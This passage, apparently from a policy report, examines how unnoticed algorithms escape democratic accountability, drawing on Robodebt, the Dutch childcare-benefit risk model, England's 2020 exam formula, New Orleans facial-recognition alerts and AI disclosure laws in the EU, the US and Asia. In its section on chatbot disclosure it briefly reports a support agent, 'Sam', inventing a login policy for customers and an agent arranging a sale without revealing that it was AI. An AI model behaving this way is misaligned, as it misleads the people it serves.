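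One of the exceptions was the Senate race in South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Andrews evidently thought that data centers would influence more voters than anything AI software did.

The industry's losses are weaker evidence of a backlash than they look. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI groups had spent $74.7 million backing the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But more than $64 million of this was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race. Most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those backed by the network that wants stronger safeguards, which suggests they lost because they were Republicans in a Democratic year.

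### Whether AI is too prominent to be submerged

Public attention to AI is the strongest objection to comparing it with Mettler's submerged state. People don't demonstrate against the mortgage interest deduction, but about half of US adults have heard a lot about AI, and dozens of towns have voted on the industry's buildings. According to this objection, if people still have little control over AI, it can't be because AI is hidden.

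But a subject can be prominent while large parts of it go unnoticed. In the 1990s, Americans argued about welfare but paid little attention to the mortgage deduction, which is also a form of government help. Similarly, public attention to AI focuses on chatbots, jobs and data centres. The systems that rank, score and screen people get much less attention, and few people in the UK have heard that AI can assess loan applications or benefit claims. None of the election polls or ballot measures described here covered these systems.

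This reply also has a weakness, because some uses of AI lack political weight even when people notice them. Sanders and Schneier thought in March 2026 that objections to AI customer support and AI-made media had "limited political salience". Making a scoring model as familiar as a support chatbot might therefore create very little political pressure.

Laws from 2025 give some support to each side. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and California passed safety rules for companion chatbots. Both deal with AI that people can see. But California and New York also passed safety laws for developers of the most powerful models, which few voters could have described. Experts and advocacy groups had pressed for those laws, and AI companies disagreed about them. Culpepper's argument is about organised,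 united business, so it predicts less when companies disagree.

Rules on scoring and screening were harder to pass and bring into force. California's legislature passed a union-sponsored bill that would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems used in decisions about them and limited the use of those systems in discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Colorado passed a broad law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending in 2024, but in August 2025, after businesses pressed for changes, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026.

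Even so, business did not win every contest that drew little public attention. In October 2025, new rules from California's Civil Rights Council confirmed that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated hiring tools. The Council, a specialist regulator, could act without waiting for voters to notice, and the California bill reached the governor's desk because unions were paying attention on workers' behalf.

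The fight over state laws shows more directly how salience protects some rules but not others. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing his administration to sue states over their AI laws and withhold funds from them, which Sanders and Schneier see as delivering what the industry wanted. The order also called for a federal law to override state AI rules, with exemptions for rules on child safety and data centres, subjects on which voters were already vocal. It proposed no exemption for rules on hiring or lending, and criticised Colorado's law by name. However, the proposed exemptions also covered state governments' own use of AI, which few voters know much about, so salience can't explain the whole list.

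## When governments use algorithms that citizens cannot see

Hidden algorithms should matter most to democratic accountability when the state uses them, because voters can remove a government but not a bank's managers. Three scandals help to test this. Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme, demanded money from welfare recipients who did not owe it. Dutch tax officials falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model. In England, a formula lowered about two in five A-level grades in August 2020. Robodebt lasted more than four years and the Dutch model stayed out of public view for about six years, but the government dropped the English formula four days after students got their results.

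Only the Dutch model was AI in the usual sense, because it learned from data. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and the exam formula used conventional statistics. All three are still relevant to invisible AI, because a person who cannot see how an agency reached its decision has the same difficulty whether the agency used arithmetic or a trained model.

### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Australians on unemployment benefit report their earnings every fortnight, and the more they earn, the less benefit they get. Employers give the tax office earnings totals for longer periods. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, Robodebt spread each person's total evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what she had reported. If the average was higher, she had to show that she had not under-reported her earnings. If she couldn't, the government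 demanded repayment.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the rest, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her tax record shows A$13,000. If it also lists her as employed for the whole year, averaging gives A$500 a fortnight (13,000 ÷ 26), and she appears to have left A$500 unreported in each of the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits. *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation by Australia's acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes a similar case. Ms H left a job in November 2010, but her tax record listed her as working there until the following June, and the department told her she owed A$5,874.53. It later cut the debt to zero.

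The government had compared tax and benefit records for years before this, but staff had checked the results. The comparison found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest, using legal powers to get pay records from employers. Under the new system, the department expected to follow up 783,000 cases in 2016–17, about 39 times as many. It stopped asking employers for records and left claimants to find their own payslips, some of them six years old.

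The department's first letters asked people to "confirm" their income, but did not explain averaging or give the phone number of the team that could help. Mr S, a casual security guard, confirmed his yearly total because it was correct, and received a debt of A$3,777 that was later reduced to zero. One woman's letters went to her parents' address, where she had not lived for years. Victoria Legal Aid's *'It felt like guilty until proven innocent'* (2019) reports that Deanna Amato found out about her debt when the government took her tax refund.

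These people could see that they had a debt and which agency wanted the money, but not that thousands of other debts rested on the same false assumption. In 2016 the department sent debt notices to 1.57 million people, and only about 127,000 of those notices came from the automated system, so a wrong one looked routine. The scheme also had four official names in under five years, listed in Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, while critics called it "Robodebt".

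Even so, people noticed the pattern soon after the letters went out in bulk. Full automation began in September 2016, and the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of the year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), in which the Australian financial regulator APRA summarises the later public inquiry. In *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt*, Wilkie (2023) recalls raising the alarm that year as an MP, after hearing from distressed constituents. Volunteers set up a website, Not My Debt, where people could post their stories and find others with the same one.

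The Ombudsman received only 241 complaints about automated debts between November 2016 and January 2017, or about one for every 525 people who received such a debt in 2016. The periods don't match exactly, and many people will have complained to the department or an MP instead, but an overseer who judged the problem by the number of complaints he received would have badly underestimated it.

### Why exposure did not stop it

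The scheme ran for almost three more years after that wave of criticism. In April 2017, Glenn criticised the letters, the online system and the burden on claimants, but also judged the debts accurate on the information the department held. Under that standard, Ms H's debt counted as accurate until she proved it wrong.

Neither the Ombudsman's office nor the cabinet had full information. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official there, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. The proposal that the cabinet approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Mark Withnell, an official at the department that ran the scheme, had intentionally misled Social Services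 staff while the proposal was being drafted.

Claimants were not the only people who could not see the method, but at least one minister knew about it. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes the public inquiry's conclusion that Scott Morrison, then Social Services Minister, knew the proposal involved averaging, had received advice weeks earlier that it would need a change in the law, and did not ask why that warning had disappeared.

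An appeals tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases, but this did not stop the scheme. A claimant who won got her own debt corrected, and other claimants rarely heard of it because the tribunal did not routinely publish rulings at that level. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important rulings and telling the public when the government automates decisions. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, the department recalculated it to zero, which left the court with little to decide. An agency that can settle each case separately can avoid a court ruling on its method for a long time.

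Lawyers did more than voters or journalists to stop Robodebt. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented Masterton, also brought Amato's case. In November 2019 the government conceded that it could not defend the debt, and it abandoned the scheme the next morning (Carney, 2020).

By then the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, without a legal basis, and collected A$751 million of it. In June 2026 Beach approved a settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from 2021 and the repayment of the debts. Taxpayers bore those costs. The consequences for politicians are harder to identify. The government won the May 2019 election, with Morrison now prime minister, while the scheme was still running. He apologised in June 2020 and lost office in May 2022, but voters had many other reasons to remove him. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission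 found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson, but none by Morrison or the three other officials it had investigated. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because prosecutors could not have used the key admissions in a criminal trial.

### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare and polices claims for it. In 2013 it adopted a "risk classification model" that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model adjusted itself as it learned from experience, and that it used citizenship as an input, giving higher risk scores to applicants who were not Dutch. Officials suspended the benefits of the parents it selected and investigated them without being able to see what had produced a particular score.

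Parents learned even less. Officials asked them for more evidence but often would not say what was missing or wrong. A parent who had left a signature off a contract might have to repay a large sum at once, and some families lost their homes. Parents, journalists and politicians could not get meaningful information about the model or even its existence.

The public learned about the false accusations before it learned about the algorithm. In 2014 several hundred families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven lost their benefits at around the same time, and a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, took up their cases. The Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the families' treatment in 2017. From 2018, reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two MPs, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, made it a national scandal. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that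 the use of a self-learning algorithm came out only in 2019.

Unlike most victims, the Eindhoven families shared a childminding agency and could compare letters. Elsewhere, a parent who lost her benefit had no particular reason to think that others had lost theirs.

The model's share of the harm is less clear than many accounts suggest. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) attributes the wrongful accusation of 26,000 families to an algorithm that disproportionately targeted people with dual nationality or a migrant background. Amnesty International, which studied the model more closely, calls it a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. The article in Politico opens with the case of Chermaine Leysner, who received her demand for repayment in 2012, the year before the tax authority adopted the model. The model helped to decide whom officials investigated,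 but what happened next depended on harsh rules and on pressure to recover enough money to cover the cost of the fraud operation. Parents could have suffered much the same treatment if clerks had chosen the cases.

The political consequences came mostly from parliament rather than from voters. The junior finance minister responsible resigned in December 2019, and the whole Dutch cabinet followed in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry. But in the election two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party gained a seat, and the same four parties formed the next government, again under Rutte.

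### Exam grades in England

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. The regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade in each subject and to rank the students from strongest to weakest. Teachers tend to estimate generously, so Ofqual designed a formula to keep grades in line with earlier years. For most classes, the formula started from the school's past grades in that subject, adjusted them for how well the new students had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

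Suppose 10% of a school's past chemistry students got the top grade, and this year's class of 20 has a similar record. The first two students in the ranking get the top grade. If the teacher thought five deserved it, three of them lose it because of earlier students' results.

Ofqual was open about the formula's existence. It held a consultation in April that drew more than 12,000 responses and published an outline of its method in the following months. The Royal Statistical Society offered help but would not accept Ofqual's confidentiality terms, so outside statisticians had less access than they wanted. Some experts and MPs raised concerns, but there was no public uproar.

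That changed on 13 August, when students received their results. The formula had lowered 39% of grades below the teachers' estimates. In classes of five or fewer, Ofqual had relied on the teachers' grades, which helped private schools because their classes are smaller. The share of top grades (A and A*) rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives. Students protested outside the Department for Education, and some chanted abuse about the algorithm. On 17 August the government dropped the formula and let students have their teachers' grades if these were higher.

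Nobody had to expose the algorithm's use. Within a fortnight of the results, the head of Ofqual had resigned and the government had announced that the top civil servant at the Department for Education would leave. The Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, stayed in post for another year.

### Why one took days and the others took years

| | Robodebt | Dutch risk model | England's exam formula |
|---|---|---|---|
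| Was it AI? | No, averaging | Yes, a self-learning model | No, a statistical formula |
| How people met it | Separate letters over several years | Separate investigations over several years | Results for a whole year group on one morning |
| Did the public know of it beforehand? | Hardly | No | Yes |
| How long it lasted | July 2015 to November 2019 | From 2013; public knowledge from 2019 | Four days after results |
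| What brought it down | Test cases in court | A lawyer, MPs, journalists and inquiries | Protest by students, parents and schools |
| Who paid politically | No minister clearly | The cabinet, briefly | Two senior officials |

The one algorithm in the table that people knew about was also the one that was abandoned quickly, which seems to support the argument about invisible AI. But people had known about it for months without much protest, before they saw how it affected them. On results day, students could compare their grades with their teachers' opinions of them, a national figure showed how many others had lost out, and everyone knew which government had approved the formula. Arnold's conditions of visibility and traceability were therefore met on the same day. Knowing about the algorithm helped with traceability but did little until people could see their losses.

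Robodebt is the most useful case for judging how much invisibility matters, because it went from obscure to notorious while it was still running. It was about 18 months old when criticism peaked at the turn of 2017, and it lasted another 35 months, so public ignorance can account for at most about a third of its life. Even that is a generous estimate, since full automation began only in September 2016 and the outcry followed within about three months. Although the people affected were scattered, they were quite able to find one another when enough of them got letters at once.

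Something other than the total number of people affected must explain the other 35 months, because Robodebt claimed money from more people than there were A-level students in England that summer. But those people were spread out over time. At a steady rate, 433,000 people over the life of the scheme is about 8,000 a month, and the department sent debt notices to well over a million people in a single year.

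Class and reputation probably mattered a good deal. Nobody thought the students had done anything wrong, and many of their parents were people ministers were used to hearing from. Australia's welfare recipients faced a government that had promised to crack down on people "rorting" (cheating) the system. In a passage that Beach quotes, the inquiry found that Alan Tudge, the minister in charge of the scheme in 2017, had used information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which it called an abuse of power. People who receive a letter implying that they cheated may also prefer not to talk about it. The Dutch parents were in a similar position, and many belonged to ethnic minorities. But class is not a neat explanation, because the exam formula favoured private schools, and this unfairness was one of the protesters' best arguments.

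Timing and money also helped the students. They stood to lose university places within days, so the government couldn't wait for the anger to pass. Scotland had already abandoned a similar system on 11 August. Ministers also had an alternative, since Ofqual already held the teachers' grades. Ending Robodebt, by contrast, meant giving up most of a savings package that the government had estimated at A$1.7 billion over five years, and then paying people back.

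These advantages all work in the same direction, and three cases are too few to show how much each contributed. A whole year group that loses out on the same day, with a deadline and a cheap remedy, could probably challenge even an unannounced algorithm successfully, while a few thousand scattered claimants might well fail against one that everybody knew about.

### Facial recognition in New Orleans

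Governments still use AI that the public learns about only later. In May 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that police in New Orleans had received automatic alerts for two years whenever Project NOLA, a private network of street cameras, matched a passer-by to a list of wanted people. A 2022 city ordinance allowed the police to use facial recognition only to look for specific suspects in violent crimes, and required them to report its use to the city council. According to the *Post*, the alerts played a part in dozens of arrests, but the police left the alerts out of their reports to the council. The police chief had paused the alerts in April.

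The people arrested were the most likely to object, but someone stopped in the street sees the officers and not the alert on the officers' phones. The council had written the rule but couldn't see that the police were breaking it. It is therefore hard to blame the two years of secrecy on an inattentive public. Exposure did not settle the matter in the critics' favour, since within weeks council members were considering an ordinance that would allow live facial recognition.

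### Who gets the blame

After the exam results, the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, told school pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. Legal scholars and ethicists have long worried that officials will use algorithms in this way to avoid blame. Researchers tested this concern in 2021 and 2022 with an invented story about an American judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then causes another crash and kills a pedestrian. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone, and others that the judge had followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

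In the first experiment, 2,765 participants rated blame on a scale from 0 to 100. They blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm's advice 9 points more than one who had decided alone, and a judge who had ignored its advice to send the driver to prison 6 points more. They blamed the algorithm too, but did not blame the judge any less for it. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect.

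These differences are small and did not affect whether people would vote for the judge. In a second experiment, with 1,423 participants, the effects pointed the same way but were too weak to distinguish from zero. The safest reading is that relying on an algorithm neither protects an official nor does much extra damage. People seemed to blame the judge more when they thought judges should use their own judgement, though the researchers treat this explanation cautiously.

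Officials may still act as though the algorithm protects them. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky and found that, in borderline cases, an algorithm's lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely. She suggests that judges expect to be blamed less for a bad outcome if they followed the recommendation. If the experiments are right, the public does not blame them any less.

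The experiments also give a rough idea of what an official gains by hiding an algorithm. A judge who secretly follows a model appears to have decided alone, and the experiments found that people blame judges almost equally whether they follow a model or decide alone. Hiding the model therefore does little to reduce the blame once people know about the mistake, but it can stop them from connecting that mistake with others. The experiments couldn't capture this effect because they described a single judge and a single death, whereas Robodebt produced hundreds of thousands of small wrongs and no obvious person to hold responsible for any of them. The experiments also dealt with undue leniency, and people may react differently when an algorithm accuses someone falsely.

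### What people expect of governments that use AI

In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asked people in its member countries how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six things when using AI.

| Outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better suited to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
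| Transparency about how and where government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

The largest group, 35% of respondents, were confident in none of the six outcomes. Up to a quarter were neutral or didn't know, depending on the outcome. On transparency, that leaves roughly four in ten who doubted that governments would be open about their use of AI.

This low opinion is about the future, because the question was how agencies "could use AI". The answers therefore don't show whether people know that their government already uses it, or whether they have any particular system in mind. The OECD warns against reading them as fully informed views. More than 40% of people in the UK were confident in none of the six outcomes. The share was also above 40% in Estonia, Iceland and Norway, so past scandals such as the UK's exam grades are at best part of the reason.

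People who knew more about AI had higher expectations of it. About three in ten of those who could explain AI to someone else were confident in five or six of the outcomes, compared with about one in ten of those unfamiliar with it. This is some evidence against the idea that familiarity breeds resistance, but it doesn't prove that learning about AI reassures people, since those who like technology may also read more about it.

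Distrust was also higher among people with less education (42% had no confidence in any of the outcomes, compared with 28% of the highly educated) and among those worried about money. These groups overlap with the people whom benefits agencies are most likely to score, and in Pew's quiz people with less education and lower incomes were the least able to recognise AI. Many of them already expect governments to use AI badly, but a claimant with that general suspicion still has no particular decision to appeal against and cannot tell whether AI was used badly in her own case.

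## Laws that require AI to be disclosed

A benefits claimant who suspects that a model scored her can be certain only if someone is required to tell her. Since 2018, legislators in Europe, Asia and the United States have created many requirements to disclose AI, but few of them would help her yet. The strictest rules apply to machines that can pass for people and to pictures or recordings that can pass for real ones. Rules on scoring are weaker or take effect later, and most laws do not cover recommendation systems.

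The European Union has the broadest rules. Article 50 of its 2024 AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It places some duties on providers, the organisations that develop AI systems and release them under their own name, and others on deployers, which use the systems in their work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how regulators should read the article. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

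### When people talk to a machine

Under Article 50(1), a provider must design any AI system that interacts directly with people, whether by chat, phone or email, so that they learn it is AI no later than the first exchange. The Commission accepts an opening line or a visible label in most cases. It does not accept a sentence in the terms and conditions, a vague name such as "assistant", or a general statement that a website uses AI. The system must also identify itself as AI whenever someone asks. Systems that handle complaints, give financial advice or act as companions will probably have to repeat the notice.

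Cursor's support agent "Sam" would have broken this rule if it had written to European customers after August 2026. A notice that Sam was an AI would have given customers an earlier reason to doubt the login policy it invented, though it would not have stopped Sam from inventing the policy.

The disclosure rule does not cover a support worker who drafts replies with AI, checks them and sends them herself. The Commission adds that the possibility of human review is not enough for a reply to be exempt. But customers can't tell a carefully checked reply from one that a worker approved in two seconds, so they depend on the company to apply the distinction honestly.

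A provider need not disclose that a system is AI if this is already obvious. The test is whether a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with AI. A code-review tool sold only to programmers and a character in a single-player game meet this test, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website does not. The Commission also rules out the exception wherever children, elderly people or others who know less about AI might use the system. Its reason, which Pew's and Gallup's surveys support, is that people can know that chatbots exist and still not recognise one when they encounter it.

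The European Commission interprets EU law as requiring AI agents to disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting. It published this interpretation about two months before Meta's Muse arranged a keyboard sale in Matt Robb's name. The rule did not cover that sale, which was in Toronto, but in the EU the duty to disclose would have fallen on Meta as the provider, not on Robb. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will contact people must build it to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The buyer would then have known that he was dealing with an AI agent acting for Robb.

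Police may use undercover AI agents without disclosing them if the law authorises it, but a chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still identify itself. The Act also exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell AI from a human in conversation. Covert AI posts like those on r/changemyview might therefore escape Article 50 in the EU too, although data protection law and research ethics rules would still apply.

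The requirement that a system "interact" with people excludes many more systems. The Commission says the rule does not cover recommendation systems, spam filters, simple route planners or back-office systems that support decisions. Most of the everyday AI that people fail to recognise is therefore exempt.

California has an earlier, narrower law on bots, in force since July 2019. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. A company that discloses the bot is not liable under it. Sam was answering paying customers about a login fault, so a prosecutor would have struggled to show that the deception was meant to sell anything. The law also defines a bot as an account that is wholly or almost wholly automated, so it may not cover a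 real seller's account that an agent uses occasionally.

California's companion-chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to say clearly that a companion is AI if a reasonable person could take it for a human, whatever the operator intended. Operators must also remind users they know to be children of this at least every three hours. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it would not have covered Sam either.

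Other American states have made their own choices about who has to speak first:

- Maine has required businesses since September 2025 to tell consumers about a chatbot that they might reasonably mistake for a person.
- Utah cut back its 2024 law a year later. Most businesses now have to disclose AI only when a customer clearly asks, while members of licensed professions must volunteer it in sensitive conversations.
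- Texas has required state agencies since January 2026 to tell people that they are talking to AI, even when it is obvious.
- New York has required companion chatbots since November 2025 to identify themselves at the start and every three hours in a long conversation.

Utah's rule helps least with invisible AI, because customers have to suspect they are dealing with a machine before they would think to ask. Few of the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study asked outright, even though their task was to identify the machine. Texas's rule applies to government, where unrecognised AI matters most for democratic accountability, but it covers conversations with AI and not the scores AI produces for use in decisions.

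### When people see AI-made content

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for marking and labelling. Under Article 50(2), providers must put a machine-readable signal in the text, images, audio and video their systems generate, and offer a way to detect it. Under Article 50(4), deployers must add a notice that people can see or hear to deepfakes and some published text. Deployers can't rely on the hidden marking, because people would need a tool to find it.

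Marking AI content helps only people who check for the marks. The Act requires providers to inform people by their "first exposure" to content, but for marking, the Commission interprets this as the moment when someone decides to verify where the content came from. Someone who believes a fake video has no reason to check it. Social media companies could check for everyone, but Article 50 does not require this of platforms that only host other people's content. The Commission "strongly encourages" platforms to preserve markings and labels.

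The EU has delayed only the marking duty in Article 50(2). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply. Chatbot notices and visible labels still had to be in place in August, even for older systems, although some legal summaries, including Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026), describe the delay as if it covered all the transparency duties.

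A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) reports that six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), providers who sign must generally use both digitally signed metadata (information attached to a file) and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is good enough. Plain text can't carry metadata. Signatories must also offer detection tools, generally for free, and make their watermark detection work with other providers' by February 2027.

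For visible labels, deployers can use the standard EU icons in the code's annex or design their own to its specifications. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate in July 2026. Signing it does not prove compliance, as the law firm Reed Smith points out, but regulators will mainly check whether signatories do what the code requires. Companies that don't sign can expect more questions. The code does not cover chatbot notices.

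The Act broadly defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission includes things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic portrait of an invented person can count. The deployer's intentions don't matter. A video of a politician giving a speech he never gave needs a label, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. An obviously artistic or satirical deepfake still needs a disclosure, but its maker can place it where it does not spoil the work.

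The biggest gap in the EU AI Act's disclosure rules is that they do not apply to people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way. The European Commission's examples include individuals who spread deepfakes on social media. A campaign that fakes a recording of its opponent must label it, but a supporter who does the same in their spare time need not. The company whose software the supporter used must still mark the file as AI-generated, but this helps only if the marking survives and somebody looks for it.

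Published text needs a label if it informs the public on a matter of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. The review must include fact-checking, so a spell-check or a quick glance doesn't count. The exception no longer applies if AI substantially edits the text after the review. The publisher should make it easy to find out who is responsible.

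Under the EU's editorial exception, many of the American newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues found to contain undisclosed AI text would need no label if an editor had checked the facts. Readers would not learn about the AI, but they would know whom to blame for a mistake. That is a reasonable trade-off for accountability, because an editor can answer for the article. It works less well for readers who want to judge a newspaper's overall use of AI, because they can't see how often the newspaper uses it. Public safety warnings that an official has approved are also exempt, so a government can publish AI-written warnings without disclosing the AI.

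California's AI Transparency Act covers pictures, video and sound but not text. It requires companies whose generative AI has more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved its start to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. The amendment also requires large platforms, from January 2027, to look for this hidden information and show it to users, a step the EU only encourages.

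California was less successful with election deepfakes. In 2024 it passed one law against deceptive AI content about candidates and another that required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advert, sued. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the first law because it violated free speech, and the second because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The judge had earlier objected to the label required on parodies, which had to be as large as the biggest text in the video and would have filled Kohls's whole screen.

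That case did not cover a third Californian law, which requires political committees to state in their adverts if AI generated or substantially altered them. American courts are therefore likely to treat a rule requiring a short notice from campaigns quite differently from a rule about what anyone may post. A New York law requires shops that set personalised prices to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". In October 2025 another federal judge dismissed a claim by a retailers' group that this law violated free speech.

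Several Asian countries put more of the burden on platforms. China has required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-made content since September 2025. Chinese platforms must check the metadata and tell users whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. India's rules, in force since February 2026, require large social media companies to ask users whether a post is AI-made, check the answer by technical means and label AI-made posts. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, companies that offer generative AI must label its output, but ordinary people who post that output do not have to.

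Since March 2022, China has also required companies to tell users clearly that an algorithm recommends content to them, and to let them switch off personalised recommendations. Chinese users may therefore recognise this kind of AI more often than Europeans do, but they can't vote out the officials who oversee it.

### When AI helps to decide

The AI Act gives people two rights when "high-risk" AI systems help to make important decisions about them. These systems include those that assess creditworthiness, claims for public benefits and job applications. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to such a system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out the right of anyone significantly harmed by a decision to ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision.

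Under the duty to inform, the woman with the bank letter would learn about the score. This duty matters most for attribution, the second link in the argument about invisible AI. But the regulation that delayed marking also postponed the duties for these systems, including this one, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The right to an explanation was not postponed, but it depends on rules for classifying systems as high-risk that were. A bank could therefore argue that nobody can use this right until December 2027 either.

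Even then, the Act will apply to a high-risk system that was in use before that date only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office could therefore score claimants with an existing model for nearly four more years before the Act obliged it to tell them. Private lenders have no final deadline, though most will eventually replace their models.

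Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Organisations must tell people that such decisions take place and give them meaningful information about the logic behind them. The word "solely" creates a loophole, because at many agencies, such as the Dutch tax authority, an official makes the final decision using the model's output.

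The Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 it added, in an Austrian case about a refused mobile phone contract, that companies must explain intelligibly how they used a person's data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. These rulings help people who already know enough to ask, but organisations often give the initial notice in a privacy policy when they collect the data, long before any refusal.

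The GDPR applies whether or not a system counts as AI. But the AI Act might not have covered Robodebt's averaging or England's exam formula, because neither learned from data. A law that covers only AI can miss simple calculations that harm just as many people.

Article 50(3) requires deployers to inform people exposed to systems that read their emotions or sort them into categories by their physical features, unless the law permits the system's use for investigating crime. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* notes that deployers don't have to state the system's purpose. The duty also doesn't cover systems that match a face to a name, like the one that sent alerts to police in New Orleans. Other parts of the AI Act restrict police use of live facial recognition.

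American federal law requires disclosure of the reasons for a decision more reliably than disclosure of AI. A lender who refuses credit must give specific reasons, such as too much existing debt, but doesn't have to mention a model. A landlord who rejects a tenant because of a screening report must name the company that supplied it and state that the company did not make the decision and can't explain it. This statement is legally accurate, but it encourages the tenant to blame the landlord's judgement when a score may have determined the outcome.

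Some US states have started to require disclosure. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to notify workers when they use AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal. California's privacy regulator has given businesses until January 2027 to start notifying people before using automated technology for important decisions on housing, credit or jobs. The California rule covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so companies have the same incentive as under the GDPR to keep a person nominally in charge. Colorado's 2024 law was broader because it also covered systems that were only a substantial factor in a decision.

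The notice that South Korea's law requires may not reach the people affected by the AI. Companies that offer high-impact AI, a category that includes loan screening, must notify its users in advance, but the Act distinguishes users from affected people. If a bank uses a scoring product, the bank may count as the user, and the applicant may not be told.

### Five examples in the EU and California

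The table applies these rules to five examples. The Californian column includes federal law where it adds something.

| Example | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Support chatbot | Yes. The provider must make sure customers know by the first exchange. | Only if the bot misleads customers in order to sell something or sway a vote. |
| AI-written article approved by an editor | No visible label if the editor checked the substance and someone is responsible. The AI provider must still mark the text. | No |
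| Music recommender | Not under Article 50 | No |
| Tenant-screening score | If it assesses creditworthiness, the landlord must tell applicants from December 2027, unless the system is older and unchanged. The GDPR already applies if the score effectively decides. | From January 2027, larger landlords must notify applicants if the score largely replaces human judgement. After a refusal, federal law already requires the landlord to name the screening company. |
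| Political deepfake | A campaign must label it for viewers. A private individual need not. The AI provider must mark it. | A political committee must label its adverts. Large AI providers must embed a hidden disclosure. No general label is required on individuals' posts. |

European and Californian law differ most on chatbots. A company that serves both markets may disclose its chatbot in both because one design is cheaper than two. Californians would then benefit from a law they had no part in making. But the company could also show the notice only to European customers.

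For systems like the music recommender, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Platforms can do this in their terms and conditions, but the Commission would not accept a chatbot notice there. This gap in disclosure does little harm if the system only picks songs. But the AI Act treats a system that ranks political news in much the same way, because it selects existing content without creating any or talking to anyone. The people in Eslami's study who blamed their friends for missing posts would receive no notice under Article 50 today.

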